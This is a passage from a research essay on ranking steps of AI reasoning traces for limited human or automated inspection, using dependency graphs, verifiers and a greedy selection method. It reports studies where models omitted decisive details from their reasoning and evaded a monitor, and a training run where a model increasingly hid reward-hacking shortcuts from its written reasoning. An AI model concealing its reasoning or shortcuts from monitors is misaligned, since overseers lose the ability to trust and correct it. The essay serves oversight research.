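In an explicit version used for comparison, the user told the model to act on the detail and conceal it. On everyday choices between two options, the monitor surprisingly detected more of the explicit cases (62%) than the implicit ones (16%), averaged over seven reasoning models. Models that received the instruction often mentioned it in their reasoning. When an added system prompt told the model to focus on practical factors, detection of the implicit cases fell to 5%, although the detail changed the model's choice almost as often as before.

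Detection rates varied a lot between tasks. The monitor detected 93% of the implicit cases when the detail concerned which software library to use. When the detail was a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to example questions, the monitor detected 5% for six of the models and 75% for the seventh, Grok 3 Mini. For the Claude models, the monitor saw only a summary of the reasoning, so summarising may have caused some of the omissions.

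Suppose a model compares two van-hire firms and a passing remark about one of them decides its choice, but the trace discusses only price and mileage. The graph will have nodes for the prices and distances but none for the remark, so centrality can't identify the remark as pivotal. A missing step may leave a gap that a checker can find by testing each written step against its premises. The per-day assumption leaves such a gap, because 36 doesn't follow from a charge of 12 per booking. But in the choice between firms, the stated reasons may be enough to justify the decision, and then the graph will look complete.

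Models are more likely to write a step down when they can't reach an answer without it. Duzan and Stickland rewrote some of the details as chains of facts scattered through the prompt, so the model had to reason in several steps to see which option each detail favoured. Detection on the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. Most models had to write their reasoning out once a chain reached six facts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't have to until it reached fifteen, so more capable models can probably leave more steps unwritten.

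Changes in how models work could make this worse. In September, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it reason outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. Graphs drawn from the text can't include steps a model takes this way.

#### A training run that put pressure on the written reasoning

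Training can also teach a model to omit steps. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examines a run in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The quoted passage concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended.

During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with it became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

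This was a small run, not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so reading the traces would have caught many of them. But anyone judging the run by how often the reasoning mentioned shortcuts would have thought it was improving.

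Any score that developers use as a training target, including centrality, may stop tracking importance as models learn to change the score without changing what they do.

### Edges from interventions

Researchers can measure the edges instead of inferring them from the text of the trace. Resampling, attention suppression and activation patching all do this by changing a step and recording what happens later. A decorative step would then have weak outgoing edges or none, and a wrongly attributed figure would be linked to its real source. Betweenness and path counts would be just as easy to compute on this graph.

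These methods address part of the problem, but resampling takes thousands of times as much compute as generating the trace once, and the other two methods need access to the model's internals. Patching with a predicted outcome also needs a second problem whose answer differs in a known way. Such a problem is easy to construct for a lookup or an insurance charge, but much harder for a planning step such as "try converting to decimal", because nobody can say in advance what the answer should become.

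The measured graph still contains only the steps that the model wrote. An overseer can test for an unwritten influence by removing a detail from the prompt and running the model again. Duzan and Stickland established this way that their details mattered, but they had added those details themselves. In an ordinary prompt, the overseer would have to guess which detail to remove.

Redundancy can also hide dependencies. S5 and S6 can replace each other, so removing either one alone may not affect S7. Neither would then have an edge to S7, although S7 needs at least one of them. Removing steps in pairs would reveal this but take far more runs.

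Measured influence also differs from logical support. If the model recalculated 3 × 40 whenever S1 was missing, the measured edge from S1 to S8 could be close to zero, even though the total cannot be justified without the rental. The necessity test based on joint premises would then give the wrong result, so the measured graph can't simply replace the one drawn from the text. An overseer could keep both graphs and check first where they disagree, but Lee and colleagues found so little overlap between annotated edges and those measured by attention suppression that, for now, this would probably flag most of the trace.

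## Choosing steps under a limited inspection budget

An overseer's inspection budget is the number of steps they can afford to check. The value of spending one check on a particular step is

value = risk × effect × detection

Risk is the chance that the step is wrong, effect is the chance that an error there changes the answer, and detection is the chance that the checker notices the error. (If some wrong answers would do more harm than others, the overseer can multiply by the harm as well.)

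Centrality can at best estimate a step's effect on the answer, since the graph holds little information about the risk of an error and the chance of detecting one depends on the checker. For example, Chen and colleagues' tool first sorts steps by whether they contain a checkable claim. A plan such as "try converting to decimal" contains none, so the tool has almost no chance of detecting an error in it, even though Bogdan and colleagues found that plans often affect the answer.

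Steps differ enough in their effect on the final answer to make that effect worth estimating. In the reasoning-model traces that Lee and colleagues studied, 14.4% of erroneous steps led to a wrong final answer, 6.0% fed into an answer that was right anyway, and the rest had no connection to the answer. Discarding the unconnected steps would raise the share of errors that lead to a wrong answer from 14.4% to about 70%. This probably overstates the benefit, because an abandoned attempt can make a wrong answer more likely without being connected to it.

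### Two checks on the van-hire trace

Suppose an overseer can check two steps of the van-hire trace, without knowing which errors it contains, if any. The invented error probabilities are 0.10 for S2, 0.05 for S3, 0.02 each for S1 and S8, and 0.01 for S7. An error in any of these five steps changes the answer, and the overseer always notices it when checking that step. Errors in S4, S5 and S6 never reach the answer, because the model corrects them when its two fuel costs disagree. The expected number of answer-changing errors in the trace is 0.20.

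| Rule for choosing | Steps checked | Expected errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Risk × effect × detection | S2, S3 | 0.15 |
| Birnbaum importance | Any two of S1, S2, S3, S7, S8 | 0.08 |
| Katz from the answer | S3, S8 | 0.07 |
| PageRank from the answer | S8 and one of S1, S2, S7 | 0.06 |
| SPC or degree | S8 and one of S3, S7 | 0.05 |
| Random | Any two of the eight | 0.05 |
| Betweenness | S7, S8 | 0.03 |

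When a rule produces a tie, the figure is the average over the tied choices. Betweenness does worse than random choice because it uses both checks on steps that combine earlier results, and this model rarely gets those steps wrong.

No rule can beat the product if the estimates are accurate, but centrality does better when they are bad. Suppose the model actually reads carefully and adds carelessly, so that S2 swaps risks with S8, and S3 with S7. An overseer who still relies on the old risks catches 0.03, while one who uses betweenness catches 0.15.

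Centrality also does better when the steps differ less in risk. If each of the five necessary steps has a risk of 0.04, betweenness catches 0.08, the most that any pair could, while random choice still catches 0.05. Betweenness overtakes random choice once the differences in risk in the original example shrink by more than 40%, but only because the two steps it chooses happen to be necessary. Birnbaum importance also catches 0.08 when the risks are equal, and it catches at least that much when they are unequal.

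Choosing steps by their place in the graph is more promising for long traces. Suppose a trace has 100 steps, all equally likely to contain an error, and only 20 have a path to the answer. On average, ten random checks would catch 10% of the errors that matter, while ten checks among the connected steps would catch 50%. The overseer only needs to know which steps are connected. Ranking those 20 would help only if some affected the answer more than others.

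The ranking can also change with how likely a checker is to notice an error. A checker might misread "12 per booking" just as the model did. If the chance of noticing the error in S2 fell below 20%, checking S2 would be worth less than checking S1 or S8.

### Choosing a set of steps

In the van-hire calculation, each check covers a single step, so the value of checking several steps is the sum of their individual values. A careful checker also looks at where a step's inputs came from, so two checks on the same path partly cover the same errors. The steps with the highest individual values may therefore not make the best set.

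The people who reach the most others individually may not reach the most as a group. In an example from Borgatti's *The Key Player Problem*, the two best-connected people in a social network each reach five others, but together they reach no more than either does alone. Pairing one of them with someone who reaches only three people covers the whole network. *Scaling up Group Closeness Maximization* (2017) searched real networks for the group of nodes closest to the rest, and often found that only 30–60% of the group's members were among the nodes that ranked highest individually.

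The aim should be to cover errors rather than paths. All four paths in the van-hire graph pass through S8, so an overseer who tried to cover paths would stop after checking S8 and miss the error in both versions. For a set of checks *C*, the expected number of answer-changing errors caught is

F(C) = Σⱼ rⱼ [1 − Πᵢ (1 − q(i, j))]

where rⱼ is the risk of step *j* times its effect, q(i, j) is the chance that checking step *i* exposes an error in step *j*, and the product runs over the steps *i* in *C*. The formula assumes that different checks miss an error independently.

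A greedy procedure builds the set one step at a time.

1. For each step *i* not yet chosen, add up rⱼ × q(i, j) over all steps *j*.
2. Choose the step with the largest total. If some steps take longer to check, divide each total by the time first.
3. Multiply every rⱼ by 1 − q(i, j) for the step just chosen, which leaves only the errors its check would miss.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose the checker always notices an error in the step it inspects and has a 50% chance of noticing one in a direct premise. With the original risks, the expected number of errors caught by inspecting a single step is 0.10 for S2, 0.085 for S8 and 0.05 for S3. Inspecting the top two, S2 and S8, catches only 0.135 because most of S8's value came from the chance of noticing an error in S2. The greedy procedure also starts with S2, but S8's value then drops to 0.035, so it chooses S3 next and catches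 0.15.

This objective is submodular, meaning that a check never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. When every check uses the same amount of the inspection budget, the greedy set is therefore guaranteed to catch at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best set of that size would. Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. *Group Centrality Maximization for Large-scale Graphs* (2019) also relies on submodularity, for a centrality score for whole groups. Other group scores lack it. *Advances in Exact and Approximate Group Closeness Centrality Maximization* (2026) proves that greedy selection can do arbitrarily badly on group closeness, even when choosing only two nodes.

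The guarantee also fails if two checks are worth more together than apart. A contradiction between steps 12 and 90 may be visible only to someone who reads both, so the greedy procedure might choose neither. The overseer could treat such a pair as one candidate that uses two checks. Another option is Borgatti's own procedure, which starts with a random set, repeatedly makes the swap that improves it most, and then repeats the process from dozens of other starting sets.

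### Automated readers

Centrality methods compete with models that read the whole trace and identify the first wrong step. In *LeanPRM* (October 2026), Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues tested four commercial models and several small verifiers that they had trained. The table shows three of their tests. ProcessBench contains 3,400 mathematics solutions, and its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. PRMBench contains solutions in which a language model has inserted errors. LeanPRM-Bench contains 200 proofs, and a verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly.

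| Reader | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench, first error | LeanPRM-Bench, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 80.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 47.1 | 75.3 |
| 4-billion-parameter verifier, trained on human labels | 83.0 | 43.3 | 60.3 |
| 4-billion-parameter verifier, trained on LeanPRM | 74.9 | 47.4 | 74.7 |

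The LeanPRM labels come from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A model writes each step in both ordinary language and Lean, and the first step that fails in Lean is labeled as the first error. A small verifier trained on these labels comes close to the commercial models on two of the three tests, so a capable verifier need not be expensive. The PRMBench scores are surprisingly similar for such different models, perhaps because the labels limit the scores more than the models' ability does.

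The small verifiers are process reward models, which judge each step of a solution. Developers often train them on rollouts, counting a step as good if some continuations from it reach the right answer. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a model can recover from a wrong step, so a successful continuation doesn't show that the step is correct. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model only for correctly judging whether a whole solution was right. The model still learned to check individual steps, and it scored 85.2 on ProcessBench after training on 3,200 solutions. Claude-4.7-Opus scored 79.3 without special training, and the older o1-mini scored 87.9.

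Results are worse on harder or less familiar material. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label every step of 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. A leading process reward model that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 at finding the first error in these solutions, while GPT-5 scored 69.7. The weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. The models that Fan and colleagues trained correctly identified the first error in records of agents using tools only 45–49% of the time.

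A reader can also notice an error only after the step where it occurred. In the second version of the van-hire trace, someone might accept the 50 km in S3 and object only at S4, because 5 litres is too little fuel for the journey. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this by checking whether each step follows from the earlier ones and supports the next. They then compare a shortlist of possible sources of the error. A dependency graph suits this task well because the edge into S4 leads directly back to S3.

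#### Uncertainty

A model's uncertainty while writing a step is another possible sign of risk. *GUT* (2026) calculates this uncertainty from token probabilities, using measures such as entropy. It averages over short windows because an average over the whole step could hide a brief spike. For example, in "the insurance comes to 36", the model may have been unsure only of the number. The method attaches the uncertainty values to the nodes of a reasoning graph, where an overseer could combine them with a graph-based estimate of each step's effect.

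Uncertainty can't reveal a mistake that the model makes confidently. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) notes that a model may confidently derive later wrong steps from an earlier mistake. It therefore tests whether uncertainty can locate the first wrong step and "fragile" correct steps, which the model would probably get wrong if it wrote them again. Fragile steps help predict future failures, but checking them in the current trace finds no error. S2 would show uncertainty if the model had hesitated between two readings of the charge, but not if it had never considered the right one.

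### When a graph is worth drawing

The inspection budget matters for human review and resource-intensive tests, but not when an automated reader can check every step. Labeling the 1,860 steps in *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step, including three rounds of review. At that rate, a person would need more than two working days to check a 62-step trace.

It is natural to have an automated reader estimate the risk of every step, use a graph to estimate the effect, and have a person check the few steps where risk times effect is highest. If the reader is confident about one step, the graph adds little to the choice. The graph is more useful when the reader flags many steps, because it can separate flags in abandoned attempts from flags on the way to the answer, and show that several flags along one path may come from a single mistake.

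The overseer should also worry about errors that every reader misses. In one set of runs, all four commercial models in the LeanPRM study mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared fewer than one on average. Some of the 26 labels may be wrong. When Claude Opus 5 audited 30 flagged steps from the unfiltered data in each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 in each class to be sound. But Claude Opus 5 was one of the four models, so it may have missed the same real errors again.

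Adding more readers of the same kind won't fix a shared blind spot, and neither will the product, because a step that every reader accepts gets a low estimated risk. The overseer could reserve part of the budget for random checks of steps that the answer needs, whether or not a reader has flagged them. If every reader accepted the misread insurance charge in S2, two random checks among the five necessary steps would include S2 40% of the time, compared with 25% among all eight steps. These checks seem to merit a modest share of the budget, at least where a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

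Extra effort can also go into checking every step or reasoning for longer. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared a model that read whole proofs with an agent that checked every step against strict rules. The model found the errors in 8 of 10 invalid proofs, and the agent rejected all 10. The sample is tiny, but the two proofs whose errors the model missed were plausible arguments built on unfamiliar mathematics, where shared blind spots seem most likely. For automated checks on easier problems, *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) found that choosing when to verify avoided many unnecessary checks and harmful changes to answers, but that letting the model reason for longer from the start used compute more efficiently.

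### A fair test

Software engineers have tested whether centrality helps find errors, using graphs of the dependencies between parts of a program. *Predicting Defects using Network Analysis on Dependency Graphs* (2008) reported that on Windows Server 2003, network measures had recall 10 percentage points higher than code complexity measures. The network measures also identified 60% of the components that developers considered critical, twice as many as the complexity measures.

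*Network versus Code Metrics to Predict Defects* (Premraj and Herzig, 2011) repeated the comparison on three open-source projects. Network measures again outperformed code measures when the training and test files came from the same release. They had no advantage when the model predicted defects in the next release or in a different project, which is closer to how a company would use it. *Revisiting the Impact of Dependency Network Metrics on Software Defect Prediction* (Gong, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2022) studied nine projects and found that network measures, alone or combined with code measures, helped in five of nine settings, sometimes only marginally. The five included all three settings that accounted for inspection effort, which is mildly encouraging for anyone with a limited budget.

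The first wrong step in a reasoning trace may not be the one that spoils the answer, so it can be a poor target for testing centrality scores. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* gives the example of a trace that misstates a height in step 2 and uses it consistently, while a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer. The paper's labelling rule marks step 2. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) separates the first fatal error, which breaks the whole proof, from recoverable errors before it. Fatal errors are the better target for centrality, because a score should rank step 7 above step 2 in the example. Some labels also cover the consequences of an error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mark every step after the first error as wrong, and Pandit and colleagues mark every step that derives from an earlier mistake. Under either rule, scores that favour late steps would tend to do better,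 so the test should count only the original error.

A score can also be tested against resampled importance, but this checks only how well it estimates a step's effect, while labelled errors test the whole choice of which steps to inspect. The two results could easily differ, since a score might find influential steps that are nearly always right.

The main measure should be recall at a fixed budget, which is the share of flawed traces in which the target is among the *k* steps chosen. For resampled importance, the equivalent is the share of a trace's total importance that those *k* steps hold. The budget should also be measured in words, because a score that favours long steps would otherwise allow more text to be inspected within the same budget.

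Each centrality score should then face these competitors:

- **Random choice.** Five random checks in a 62-step trace find a given error 8% of the time.
- **Position.** Pandit and colleagues found that errors tend to appear in the middle of a solution, after a few correct steps. The baseline should learn the typical positions from separate traces.
- **Step length.** Longer steps have more room for mistakes. Length also did well as a baseline for whole traces in the study by Banfi and colleagues.
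- **Degree.** If betweenness or PageRank can't beat a count of edges, there is no reason to compute it.
- **An automated reader.** The test should rank steps by the reader's estimate of risk alone, and again after multiplying that estimate by the centrality score.

The comparison with the reader matters most to an overseer who already has one. To keep it fair, the model that draws the graph should also be tested as a reader, since its edges may reflect its own judgement of which steps are sound. It shouldn't see the error labels or the correct answer. Another control is to rewire the edges at random while keeping each step's degree and the order of the steps. If a centrality score does equally well on the rewired graph, its success doesn't come from the actual dependencies between steps.

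Following Premraj and Herzig, the test should use new problems and traces from a model that was not used to choose the score or its settings. It also needs a few hundred flawed traces. With only 20, a measured recall of 35% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, enough to hide most plausible differences between scores.
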